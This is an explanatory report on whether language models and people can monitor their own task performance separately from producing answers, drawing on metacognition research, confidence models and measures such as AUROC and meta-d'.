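# Whether learned systems can monitor their own task performance separately from acting

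## What it would mean to monitor separately from acting

A learned system, such as the language model behind a chatbot, gets its abilities from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. It acts when it produces an output for a task, such as an answer, a proof or a choice. Some systems can also monitor, which means judging whether their output meets the task's standard, the condition it must satisfy to count as a success. Using that judgement to change what happens next, for example by revising the answer or declining to give one, is called regulation.

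Psychologists study monitoring and regulation in people as metacognition, and since 2023 the term has spread to research on language models. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed this research in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found no agreed definition of the term and conflicting evidence on how far models have the ability, if at all. Part of the problem is that a system might judge its work well using only the skill it used to do the work.

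A language model might answer 398 when a user asks for 17 × 24, then reply "no" when the user asks whether that is right. The reply is correct, since the product is 408. But at least four processes could have produced it, and they differ considerably in how much they depend on the ability to multiply.

### Four routes to the same "no"

The model may simply have been unsure when it answered. Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains for non-experts that each run of the model yields a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then one token is added to the text and the model runs again. So 398 already had a probability when the model answered, say 0.4, with the rest spread over 408, 418 and other candidates. If the model's later "no" only reports that low probability, the judgment adds nothing to what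 the model had already computed in answering, though the report may still be useful to the person who gets it.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, argue that a pure readout of this kind could never indicate an error, at least where the model always outputs its most probable token, because the chosen answer is then by definition the best supported one. That seems slightly too strong, since a probability of 0.4 is reason enough to reply "probably wrong", though it gives no reason to prefer 408.

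The model may also have checked its answer of 398 by working out 17 × 24 again, getting 408 and comparing the two results. This check uses multiplication both to answer and to judge, and adds only the comparison. It tends to fail where the solver fails. Suppose the model got 398 by splitting 24 into 20 and 4, taking 4 × 17 to be 58 instead of 68, and adding 340 and 58. If it makes the same slip the second time, it gets 398 again and accepts the wrong answer. Splitting 17 into 10 and 7 instead (240 + 168) avoids that slip, so solving again can catch errors, but it still depends on the ability to multiply. *Variation in Verification* (2025) cites earlier findings that models better at solving a problem are also better at verifying solutions to it. The paper still treats verification as a capability worth studying in its own right, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

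The model may also have based its reply on the kind of question. If it has learned in training that models often get two-digit products wrong, "no" is a reasonable guess without checking the answer, and the model would have given the same reply to 408. Fleming, Dolan and Frith (2012), in *Metacognition*, make a parallel point about people. A confidence rating is a judgement about a decision, yet it may rest on information about the stimulus and involve no representation of the decision. The mechanism that estimates difficulty could well be distinct from the one that produces the answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a case study of how a model distinguishes the entities it knows about from those it does not, and concludes that separate self-modelling circuits can answer questions about a model's knowledge without any introspection on its internal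 states. However, a difficulty estimate does not depend on the particular answer the model gave. For a similar reason, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, require that a test of introspection not be solvable from cues in the input.

Finally, a system can reject 398 as the product of 17 and 24 without ever finding the correct answer, 408. Because 24 is a multiple of 3, the product must be one too, and 398 is not (its digits add up to 20). Some other obvious checks would miss the error, because 398 is about the right size and ends in 8, as 7 × 4 = 28 requires.

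People do something like this. Kahneman's *Of 2 Minds* uses the same product, and notes that a reader sees at once that 12,609 and 123 are implausible, but cannot be certain without some work that the answer is not 568. The rule about multiples of 3 also excludes 568. Lemaire (2010), in *Executive Functions and Strategic Aspects of Arithmetic Performance*, describes an experiment in which people judged equations such as 4 × 38 = 154 and 4 × 38 = 153. Both are false, but people rejected 153 faster. Lemaire suggests that people have to calculate the product and compare it with 154, but can reject 153 because it is odd, and a product with an even factor cannot be odd. The difference in speed was larger when 80% of the problems broke the parity rule, as one would expect if people then used the shortcut more often.

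Masse and Lemaire (2001), in *Do people combine the parity- and five-rule checking strategies in product verification?*, added the rule that a multiple of 5 ends in 5 or 0. People rejected false products that broke both rules no faster than products that broke the five rule alone, which suggests that they pick the most efficient check instead of combining the two. These experiments show that solving again and spotting a fault are different processes in people. However, the participants were checking equations supplied by an experimenter, not their own answers.

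Changing the answer while keeping the question fixed distinguishes the four explanations. For example, 378 is a useful answer to try because it is wrong but ends in 8 and is a multiple of 3.

| What produces the verdict | Verdict if the model had answered 408 (right) | Verdict if the model had answered 378 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Readout of uncertainty | "No", if it gave 408 as hesitantly as 398 | "No", on the same condition |
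| Solving again | "Yes", if the second attempt gives 408 | "No", if the second attempt gives 408 |
| General difficulty of the question | "No" | "No" |
| Search for a fault in the answer | "Yes" | "Yes", wrongly, if it checks only the last digit and multiples of 3 |

Fault-finding is the clearest candidate for a separate competence, since it uses knowledge about products that is not a method for computing them. It is limited because passing a check proves little, although failing one proves the answer wrong. Solving the problem again counts as separate monitoring only to the extent that the second method is independent of the first. A readout of uncertainty does not count, and neither does a difficulty estimate, however good, because it does not judge the output. Real verdicts may combine these. For example, a model could solve the problem again because it is unsure of 398.

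### Nelson and Narens's two levels

Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, distinguished monitoring from regulation in human memory. They divided cognition into an object-level, which does the learning and recalling, and a meta-level, which contains a model of the object-level. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level. Regulation, which they called control, is the flow of commands down to the object-level to start, continue or stop an activity. They compared the two directions to listening and speaking on a telephone handset. The object-level has no model of the meta-level, so the relation is asymmetric. If two parts inform each other as equals, like two department chairs discussing their departments, neither is "meta" to the other.

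Monitoring and control can each exist without the other. A person speaking into a telephone learns nothing about the other end just by speaking, and a system that issues commands likewise needs another component to learn how the task is going. For this reason, Nelson and Narens called monitoring "logically (even if not always psychologically) independent" of control. Their examples include a mechanism that acts on the lower level without feedback and a "spylike" one that has information but no influence, such as a time traveller who may not alter history. In the multiplication case, a model that replies "no" and then gives 398 again when the user asks for a final answer has monitored without regulating. A model that rewrites every answer, including correct ones, whenever a user asks "are you sure?" has regulated without monitoring.

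Behaviour after a judgement is therefore a poor guide to the judgement. Nelson and Narens recount an experiment in which people studied items at their own pace and were told to continue until they were sure of perfect recall. They later recalled 49% of the items. They may have misjudged how much they had learned, or judged it well and stopped anyway. We cannot tell which from the recall score alone.

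Self-reports need the same caution. Nelson and Narens wanted psychologists to treat introspective reports as data to be explained rather than assume they are accurate, much as a student of optics examines a telescope to find out where it distorts. If the model adds that it rejected 398 "because 398 is not a multiple of 3", that explanation is another output, which may or may not describe what produced the "no".

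### How one network can hold two abilities

Nelson and Narens defined their levels by the direction in which information flows, so a meta-level need not be a separate part of the system. This matters for language models because a typical one is a single network with one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed during use. Those weights produce both the answer 398 and the model's judgment of that answer.

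The computation differs, though. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which refines it. The list at a given layer and token position is called an activation, and a last step converts the final layer's activation into probabilities for the next token. As Lincroft and colleagues explain, each position can draw on earlier positions but never on later ones. When the model began its answer, the text held only the question. By the time it judges the answer, the text also includes 398, and every position after the answer can draw on all of it, so the model could now apply a rule about multiples of 3 to that number. A model may not do this, but sharing weights between the two tasks does not rule it out. The same weights may also store knowledge that one task uses and another does not, just as a model that can translate French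 and write code has much knowledge that is useful for only one of those tasks.

Researchers have two main tools for studying what happens inside a given model. One is the probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off the model's activations. To look for monitoring, they can record activations just after the model gives many right and wrong answers, train the classifier to tell the two apart, and test it on new answers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the method's popularity to work that flourished between 2016 and 2019, which tested whether activations revealed such things as syntactic categories or sentence length. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this disconnect between the probe and the original model a main limitation.

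The other tool is an intervention, which changes an activation and measures what happens to the output. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter copies one activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the same place in the Colosseum run. If the model now completes the Colosseum sentence with "Paris", that activation was enough to change the answer. If nothing changes, the relevant information was elsewhere. One could do the same in the multiplication case by copying an activation from just after 408, in a run that ends in "yes", into the run with 398. If "no" turns into "yes", the verdict depends on something in that activation. The experimenter would still need to check that the activation encodes an assessment of the answer and not just the number 408.

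### Four senses of "separate"

Suppose two models each solve 70 out of 100 multiplication problems correctly. One flags 25 of its 30 errors and the other flags 5, and neither flags any correct answers. Monitoring is then *separable in measurement*, meaning that monitoring scores and task scores can vary independently across systems or conditions. This result would show that skill at a task doesn't determine skill at judging one's own answers. It would not explain why the models differ, since the better monitor may only be reporting its uncertainty more faithfully.

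A stronger claim is that the model has a *separate signal*, meaning that its judgement carries information about correctness that was missing from the signal that selected the output. One way to test for this is to collect answers that the model gave with the same probability and check whether its verdicts still distinguish the right ones from the wrong ones. If they do, the verdicts cannot be a pure readout. However, a model can also pass this test by solving the question again or by using information about which questions are hard, so a separate signal does not by itself imply a separate ability to evaluate answers.

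If monitoring has a *separate mechanism*, an intervention can change monitoring without changing acting, or the reverse. Fleming and colleagues cite cases in which brain damage makes people worse at judging their performance on a task but not at the task itself. Such a result shows that monitoring depends on something that acting doesn't need, but not that this something is a monitor. For example, an intervention that stopped a model from ever producing the word "no" would spoil its verdicts on its answers without affecting its multiplication, even though the damaged part isn't a monitor. Experiments of this kind therefore need control tasks, such as other yes-or-no questions.

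Singh and colleagues ask for more than this. For them, introspection in the strong sense requires a system to represent its own task-related states as such. Drawing on those states is not enough, because everything a language model does draws on them. Sentiment analysis also reads a model's internal states, they note, and no one considers it introspection. They treat the ability to separate the introspective mechanism from the task mechanism as a testable sign of such self-representation, not as its definition. This report uses "monitoring" in a less demanding sense. A fault-finder that rejects 398 is judging its output, whether or not it also represents the process that produced it.

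Monitoring is *separately learnable* if training can improve either monitoring or acting without an equal change in the other. Developers could then build better checkers without building better solvers. But such a result gives little evidence of how the model worked before training. Training might teach a model to report a signal it already had, or it might create a task-specific mechanism where no general capacity existed, as Singh and colleagues warn about fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task).

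## How a judgement can disagree with the decision it judges

If a system has reason to think that 398 is the wrong answer to 17 × 24, it is puzzling that it gave that answer, because the same reason should have counted against 398 when it was choosing. The same puzzle arises for people, who often notice a mistake as soon as they make it, without anyone telling them. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, address it with three models of a simple choice, which differ in how the evidence used to make the choice relates to the evidence used to judge confidence in it.

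### One signal for choice and confidence

All three models use the same task. The world is in one of two equally likely states, d = +1 or d = −1. For example, dots on a screen may be drifting right (+1) or left (−1). The system cannot observe d directly. It gets a noisy reading, the decision variable X_act, which follows a bell curve centred on d with standard deviation σ_act. The system chooses a = +1 if X_act is above 0 and a = −1 otherwise. With σ_act = 1, it chooses correctly about 84% of the time.

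Confidence is the probability that the choice matches the state, given the evidence the system has when it judges. In the first-order model that evidence is just X_act again, and Bayes' rule gives

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|X_act| / σ_act²))

With σ_act = 1, a reading of 0.3 makes the system choose +1 with a confidence of 0.65, and a reading of 2 makes it choose +1 with a confidence of 0.98. The bars around X_act denote its absolute value, which can't be negative, so the term e^(…) is at most 1 and confidence can't fall below 0.5. This is because any reading that made −1 the more likely state would also have made the system choose −1. A first-order system can therefore be unsure of its choice, but it can't rate that choice as more likely wrong than right.

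The floor of 0.5 assumes that there are two options and that the system always picks the better-supported one. With more than two options, confidence in the best-supported one can be lower, as with the 0.4 for 398. A system that sometimes picks at random could choose an option that its own evidence counts against.

### Evidence that arrives late

The post-decisional model lets evidence keep coming in after the choice. The confidence variable is now the old reading plus a new one:

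X_conf = X_act + X_new

If X_new is equally noisy, the formula for confidence is the same as before, except that a × X_conf replaces |X_act|. The sign now matters because the choice is already made and the total can come to favour the other option. Suppose the system reads 0.3 and chooses +1 with a confidence of 0.65. If the next reading is −1, the total drops to −0.7 and confidence falls to 0.20. The system would now choose −1, so it has detected its error.

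This explains the disagreement without any machinery for self-evaluation. After choosing, the system keeps estimating which way the dots are moving and compares its latest estimate with its choice. The total already contains everything that led to the choice, so having chosen +1 gives the system no further information about the dots.

### Two signals that partly agree

In the second-order model, the choice depends on X_act and confidence depends on a different variable, X_conf. Both follow bell curves centred on d, with noise levels σ_act and σ_conf. The correlation ρ measures how strongly their errors are related. At ρ = 0 the errors are independent, and at ρ = 1 whenever one variable is too high, the other is too.

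When the system judges its choice, it knows X_conf and it knows what it chose, but it does not have X_act. It has to infer what X_act might have been. Bayes' rule gives

P(d | X_conf, a) ∝ P(X_conf | d) × P(a | X_conf, d)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the system works out the right-hand side for d = +1 and for d = −1 and divides each by their sum. Confidence is the result for the state that matches the choice. The first factor measures how well each state explains the confidence reading. The second is the chance that the system would have made this choice in that state, given the reading. For a choice of +1 it equals

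Φ(m / s), where m = d + ρ(σ_act / σ_conf)(X_conf − d) and s = σ_act√(1 − ρ²)

Here m is the best estimate of X_act, s is the remaining uncertainty about it, and Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve below t.

Suppose both noise levels are 1, the correlation is 0, the system chooses +1, and X_conf is −1. This is the expected value of X_conf if d = −1, and it is only 0.135 times as likely if d = +1. Taken alone, it would put the probability that d = +1 at 0.12. But the choice is also evidence. The system chooses +1 with probability 0.84 if d = +1 and 0.16 if d = −1, so its choice is 5.3 times as likely if d = +1. Multiplying 0.135 by 5.3 gives odds of 0.72 to 1 that the choice was right, or a confidence of about 0.42. The system therefore judges that it probably erred, but far less firmly than it would from X_conf alone.

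If the correlation is instead 0.6, the estimate m is −0.2 when d = +1 and −1 when d = −1, and s is 0.8. The chance of choosing +1 is then 0.40 when d = +1 and 0.11 when d = −1, so the choice is only 3.8 times as likely when d = +1. The odds fall to 0.51 to 1, and confidence falls to about 0.34. Because the choice and the confidence reading now share some of their errors, the choice adds less information to the reading and offsets it less.

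With unit noise, the system catches fewer of its errors as the correlation rises. Correlation lowers confidence in this particular case of disagreement, but it also makes such cases rarer. In 100 choices, the system makes about 16 errors. It gives about 9 of them a confidence below 0.5 when the correlation is 0, but only about 5 when the correlation is 0.6. At either correlation, it also wrongly rejects about 3 correct choices. When the correlation is 1 and the noise is equal, the two variables are identical, so the second-order model becomes the first-order one and the system catches none of its errors.

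The noise levels decide how much weight each piece of evidence gets:

| σ_act | σ_conf | ρ | Confidence in a choice of +1 when X_conf is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.76 |

Confidence drops when the decision variable is noisier, because the choice is then weaker evidence of the right answer. If the confidence variable contradicts the choice, more noise in that variable raises confidence, because the contradiction is weaker evidence of an error. Strictly, both effects depend on the system's estimate of its noise rather than the actual noise. If σ_act is 1 but the system estimates it as 2, it will report a confidence of 0.23 where 0.42 is warranted. Fleming and Daw show that small mistakes of this sort can produce a range of patterns of overconfidence and underconfidence like those psychologists find in people.

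Solving 17 × 24 again by the same method gives a confidence signal that correlates strongly with the signal that produced the answer. Checking whether the answer is a multiple of 3, as it must be because 24 is, gives a confidence signal that correlates with it less.

### Judging oneself as one would judge someone else

Fleming and Daw first present the second-order model as a story about two people. One watches the dots and chooses. The other watches the same dots, sees the choice, and estimates how likely it is to be right. The second person cannot see what the first is thinking, so they rely on their own view of the dots, the choice, and some idea of how reliable the first person is and how much the two tend to make the same mistakes. The same equations apply when one person fills both roles, so judging one's own choice is computationally equivalent to judging someone else's.

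Separate monitoring therefore does not require introspection, if that means observing the process that produced the decision. The second-order calculation is most useful to a system that lacks such access. A system that could read X_act directly would learn nothing more from the choice, since X_act determines it. The system needs only the kind of knowledge about itself that it could have about another system, such as how often it is right.

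People seem to combine these factors when they judge others. In *Neurocomputational mechanisms of confidence in self and others*, participants' confidence in another player's decisions reflected both the difficulty of the decision and that player's ability. This fits the model but does not show that people judge themselves the same way, and Fleming and Daw leave open whether the brain uses the same networks for both kinds of judgement.

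### Errors that people notice

Much of the motivation for these models came from experiments in which people made simple choices under time pressure. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) reviews this work, which Patrick Rabbitt began in the 1960s. People detected and corrected their errors very reliably without feedback. Some corrections came within 10 to 20 milliseconds of the wrong response, and people made them even when the experimenter had told them not to. A correction that fast must have begun before the person could see the result of the first response.

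People are much less likely to be certain of an error when the task is hard for a reason other than haste, such as a faint or ambiguous stimulus. This fits the models. Someone who answers in haste leaves good evidence unused, and that evidence can later contradict the answer. When the evidence is poor to begin with, more of it does not help much.

Scalp recordings of electrical activity suggest that the brain responds to errors very early. In one common task, people identify the middle letter of a string such as SHS while ignoring the letters on either side. Under modest time pressure, they can get more than 20% wrong. Within 100 milliseconds of a wrong response, a negative voltage appears over the front and centre of the scalp. Researchers call this the error-related negativity, or ERN, and trace it to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. A positive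 wave, the error positivity, follows and peaks 200 to 400 milliseconds later, further back on the head.

The ERN is a poor guide to whether people know that they erred. In experiments where people had to look away from a target, they corrected all their errors but noticed only half. The ERN was equally large for noticed and unnoticed errors, whereas the error positivity, a later wave, appeared reliably only for noticed ones. Yeung and Summerfield conclude that the ERN reflects automatic correction and the error positivity reflects explicit detection.

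That division may be too sharp, since *Error awareness and the insula* describes later experiments in which people were less likely to notice an error when the ERN was smaller. However, *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity* (Dumsky, Maier and colleagues, 2025) reports that people can be aware of an error without an ERN, which is further reason to separate the ERN from awareness. The研究 used a version of the letter task that hides the target but still lets people detect some errors without knowing the correct response. This resembles rejecting 398 without having worked out 408.

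### When performance and self-evaluation come apart

Confidence does not seem to be a perfect readout of the decision variable, because brain damage often harms one without harming the other. In *Cognitive Neuroscience of Metacognition*, Friedemann, Bang and Yeung describe studies of patients with amnesia who could not recall the answers to general-knowledge questions. Only those with frontal-lobe dysfunction were also poor at predicting whether they would recognise the right answer, so poor memory does not in itself make people poor judges of their memory.

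In another study, patients with damage near the front of the prefrontal cortex made perceptual decisions as well as other people, but their confidence matched their accuracy less closely. Their confidence about memory was unaffected. The damage seems to have impaired the monitoring of perception in particular, rather than monitoring in general.

Patients with brain lesions differ from other people in many other ways, so temporary interventions are a useful complement to studies of these patients. Fleming and Daw report that magnetic stimulation of part of the prefrontal cortex changed people's confidence in a visual task but not their performance. They also describe an experiment that silenced neurons in the pulvinar, a structure deep in the brain, while monkeys judged the motion of dots. The monkeys chose to opt out more often, but their decisions were no worse. Fleming (2024), in *Metacognition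 and Confidence*, cites comparable results from disrupting the prefrontal cortex in humans and monkeys.

These results meet the test for a separate mechanism. In the second-order model, monitoring can get worse either because the confidence variable becomes noisier or because it becomes more tightly coupled to the decision variable and no longer disagrees with it when it should. Neither change affects task performance, so a loss of monitoring alone does not show which has happened. The location of the relevant signal in the brain is also unclear. Friedemann and colleagues note that no single region has turned up consistently across studies.

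Some people can perform a task well with little sense of how well they are doing. In blindsight, people with damage to the visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can discriminate stimuli there well above chance. They are poor at telling which of their responses were right. In the model's terms, they have a useful decision variable and a poor confidence variable.

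The reverse also occurs in "blind insight", where people's choices are at or near chance but their confidence still distinguishes the correct ones from the incorrect ones. A simple first-order model cannot produce this, because a signal too poor to guide the choice would also be too poor to judge it. Fleming and Daw report that milder cases, in which monitoring is better than expected from task performance, are common in their pooled data (the next section explains how to compare the two). Other researchers have attributed such results to estimation error or to shifts in how people use the rating scale. The second-order model instead allows them whenever the confidence variable is less noisy than the decision variable. In that case, the better signal may arrive too late to guide the choice, or it may not reach the part of the brain that selects the response.

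### Whether late evidence is enough

Late evidence could explain many of these findings without a second signal running alongside the first. In a study by Resulaj and colleagues that Yeung and Summerfield describe, people judged the direction of moving dots by pushing a handle towards one of two targets. The dots vanished as soon as the handle moved, yet people sometimes swerved to the other target midway, more often from wrong to right than from right to wrong. They probably did so because the brain was still processing information from the last moments of the display when the movement began. *Understanding neural signals of post-decisional performance monitoring* argues more generally that further evidence tends to support a correct choice and conflict with a wrong one, so confidence falls after an error. More recently, *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula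 drives confidence* reported that patients changed their minds in about 10% of trials, and that a model that let evidence accumulate after the decision could predict when they did so.

As a stimulus gets stronger, people usually become more confident in their correct choices and less confident in their errors. Fleming and Daw show that all three models produce this well-known pattern, so it can't distinguish between them, even though it looks like error detection. Even in a first-order system, an error on a strong stimulus requires an unusually misleading reading, and such readings mostly fall just over the line between the two choices, where confidence is low.

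In reply to the late-evidence explanation, Fleming and Daw first argue that people detect some errors so quickly that one stream of evidence may not have time to reverse itself, which suggests that evidence against the choice was building up in parallel. This argument is not decisive, because the fastest responses in Rabbitt's work were corrections, and evidence already being processed could have triggered them. A stronger reply is that people don't notice every error they correct, as they would if they noticed an error whenever late evidence reversed their choice. Yeung and Summerfield infer that some further evaluation must come between correcting an error and becoming aware of it.

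Some evidence about what that evaluation involves comes from an experiment in which Murphy and colleagues asked people to press a second button when they noticed an error. *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments* reports that a brain signal associated with accumulating evidence built up again after the response, but only when people detected an error. *Changing our minds about changes of mind* (Fleming, 2016) describes another signal, in the frontal cortex, that appeared with detected errors and influenced how much effect the later evidence had. Fleming suggests that a "quick and dirty" error signal may prompt the brain to reconsider, in which case both explanations are partly right.

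The models also make different predictions about how choosing affects confidence. In the second-order model, a system learns something from seeing what it chose, so its confidence should track its accuracy better after it responds than before. The post-decisional model predicts no such benefit unless new evidence arrives in the meantime. While revising their paper, Fleming and Daw found an earlier anagram experiment that had tested this, and people did judge their accuracy better after responding.

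*Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* (Wokke, Achoui and Cleeremans, 2020) then reported a more careful test, in which people judged whether most of a set of moving dots were red or green. A one-second blank after the dots limited how much more evidence they could gather. Relative to their skill at the task, people monitored themselves better when they rated their confidence after pressing the key, while their task performance stayed the same. The effect was small in each of the two experiments (15 and 19 participants analysed), but the combined data gave strong evidence for it.

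This counts against a perfect accumulator, but a leaky one is still possible. If a person forgets some of the evidence behind a choice, the choice gives them useful information about what was forgotten. However, Maniscalco and Lau found that a model in which confidence comes from a noisy copy of the decision evidence fitted people's ratings better than models with parallel streams. Fleming and Daw's framework can accommodate this result as a case in which the decision and confidence variables are highly correlated and the confidence variable has extra noise. That flexibility makes the framework useful as a common language, but also hard to refute as a whole. Fleming and Daw do not claim that second-order computation underlies every confidence report.

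The choice between late and parallel evidence matters less to the question of separateness than it might seem. Late evidence is a separate signal because the system did not have it when it chose, but it does not require a separate mechanism, since the process that made the decision can continue. Only the first-order account rules out a separate signal altogether. That account is the natural starting point for language models, and researchers have begun to test it against the second-order account in those models.

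## Measuring monitoring apart from task skill

Comparing these accounts in language models requires a measure of monitoring that a model cannot score well on just by being good at the task. Accuracy is not such a measure, because a model that can identify its own errors may get as many answers right as one that cannot.

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and may then withdraw any answer. Model A gets 90 right and withdraws none. Model B gets 70 right, then withdraws 24 of its 30 wrong answers and 7 of its 70 right ones.

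| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Errors withdrawn | 0 of 10 | 24 of 30 (0.8) |
| Right answers withdrawn | 0 of 90 | 7 of 70 (0.1) |
| Difference in withdrawal rates | 0 | 0.7 |
| Accuracy of the answers left standing | 90 of 100 (90%) | 63 of 69 (about 91%) |

A simple measure of monitoring is the rate at which a model withdraws its errors minus the rate at which it withdraws its correct answers. The rate for errors is not enough on its own, because a model that withdrew 80% of its answers at random would also withdraw about 80% of its errors.

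B is much worse at the questions than A, but the answers it doesn't withdraw are slightly more reliable than A's. This alone doesn't make B more useful, because it leaves only 63 right answers to A's 90. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses c points, A scores 90 − 10c and B scores 63 − 6c, so B scores higher only when c is above 6.75. But a person with limited time to check for errors can start with the 31 answers B withdrew, which include 24 of its 30 errors, whereas A gives no indication of where its 10 errors are.

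### Calibrated but uninformative

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of success. Researchers often measure it with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. A model that is right 90% of the time and states 90% confidence in every answer has an error of zero, even though its stated confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

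*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) contrasts a model like this with one that is right 80% of the time and states 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. The second model's calibration error is much worse than the first's, at 0.16 (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6), but its ratings identify every error. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives a more extreme case, in which a participant states 100% for every correct response and 99% for every incorrect one. Anyone who knew this could read "99%" as "wrong", so monitoring can be perfect even when calibration is poor. Model A's constant 90% can't be reinterpreted this way because it is the same for right and wrong answers.

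### Correcting for skill at the task

A lacks sensitivity, the ability to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones. The most common measure of sensitivity is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of correct answers above a confidence cutoff against the share of incorrect answers above it, as the cutoff falls. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) explains the area as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

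Model A scores 0.5 because all its answers tie. For Model B, "keep" can stand for high confidence and "withdraw" for low. It keeps the right answer and withdraws the wrong one in 72% of pairs, and treats both alike in 26%. Counting ties as half gives 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85.

Steyvers and Peters warn that task accuracy confounds AUROC and most similar measures. For example, when the first-order model from the previous section judges moving dots with 84% accuracy, its AUROC is 0.80. Harder dots lower its accuracy to 69% and its AUROC to 0.66, while easier dots raise them to 93% and 0.90. Its confidence uses everything in the decision variable in all three cases, so its monitoring is always as good as its evidence allows. Steyvers and Peters point out that a study that found similar sensitivity in people and language models used AUROC without controlling for accuracy.

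Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, offers a correction. It starts with a measure of task skill called d′ (pronounced "d prime"), the distance between the average evidence for the two possible states of the world, in standard deviations. With the dots, the averages were −1 and +1 and the standard deviation was 1, so d′ = 2. An experimenter can't see the evidence but can estimate d′ from the choices:

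d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is how often the system chooses +1 when +1 is true, and F is how often it chooses +1 when −1 is true. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. If H is 0.84 and F is 0.16, d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2. A habit of choosing +1 raises both H and F, so in principle it does not affect d′.

The second measure, meta-d′, is the d′ that a system would need to produce its confidence ratings if it based them directly on the decision variable without losing any information. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ measures how good the monitoring is relative to task skill.

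For example, a first-order system with a d′ of 2 might report high confidence whenever its reading is above 1 or below −1. It would then report high confidence for 59% of its right choices and 14% of its wrong ones. The next table holds the 59% fixed and varies the 14%.

| Wrong choices with high confidence | meta-d′ | Ratio, if d′ is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 14% | 2 | 1 |
| 3% | 3 | 1.5 |

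If the ratio is above 1, the system's confidence separates right choices from wrong ones better than the evidence behind the choices could. This suggests that confidence drew on information the decision did not use, which is how Liu and colleagues interpret it in their survey. The extra information might be evidence that arrived after the choice, a second attempt at the problem or a fault in the answer. A ratio below 1 is harder to interpret, because confidence may come from the decision variable with some loss or from a separate, noisier variable.

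Servajean and Servajean applied these measures to three language models: GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 in the same reply. Each estimate used 10,000 or 20,000 sentences. The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to about 0.90, and all were reliably below 1. The confidence ratings were therefore informative, but there was no sign that they drew on information beyond what the models had used to choose their answers. Because the models gave the answer and the rating in one reply, they may also have had little chance to reconsider the answer before rating it.

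The correction affected the results. AUROC rose and fell with d′ (a rank correlation of 0.9), while the ratios of GPT-5 and DeepSeek did not differ significantly between tasks. In one comparison, Mistral had a higher ratio on speech and writing than DeepSeek had on positive and negative sentences, but a lower AUROC.

### Where the ratio breaks down

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) notes that meta-d′ applies only to choices between two alternatives, whereas people mostly ask language models open questions. Cacioli explains that an open question has no pair of states from which to compute d′. If a researcher substitutes "correct" and "incorrect", d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio ends up near 1 however well the model monitors itself. Earlier versions of Cacioli's paper used the ratio this way, but the July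 2026 version drops it. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about the ratio, because storing a model's weights in a different number format changed which subjects had the best ratios but left their order by AUROC the same.

The rating scale also affects the result. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and to rate their confidence on different scales. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of its total. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100 on 68% of questions, but answered only 79% of those correctly.

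A scale from 0 to 20 raised the ratio for every model, though accuracy stayed about the same. GPT-5.2 went from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama-4-Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. A scale from 60 to 100 lowered these ratios to 0.69 and 0.63, because the models kept giving numbers near the top instead of spreading their ratings over the new range. Even ending the scale at 97 instead of 100 lowered every model's ratio slightly.

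The exact ratios are not very reliable. Dai and Wang computed d′ from the confidence ratings rather than the models' choices, so Cacioli's objection applies to their ratios. They also counted a rating as high if it was above 90% or 95% of the way up the scale, which makes the score sensitive to how a model rounds. On a scale to 100, a model can state 91, just over the first cutoff, but on a scale to 20, the first whole number above that cutoff is 19. The general finding holds despite both problems, because the same models answered the same questions about equally well and only the scale changed. Small differences between models' scores may therefore reflect how the models use numbers.

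### Cacioli's battery of 20 models

Asking a model to keep or withdraw an answer avoids numerical scales. The method goes back to the psychologists Koriat and Goldsmith, who in 1996 had people answer questions and then decide which answers to volunteer or withhold. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, April 2026) adapted it into a 524-item test for 20 models. In five groups of items, covering learning, metacognition, social cognition, attention and executive function, the model chose an answer, then decided in two probes whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it was correct. The main score was the difference in withdrawal rates, as in the example of Models A and B.

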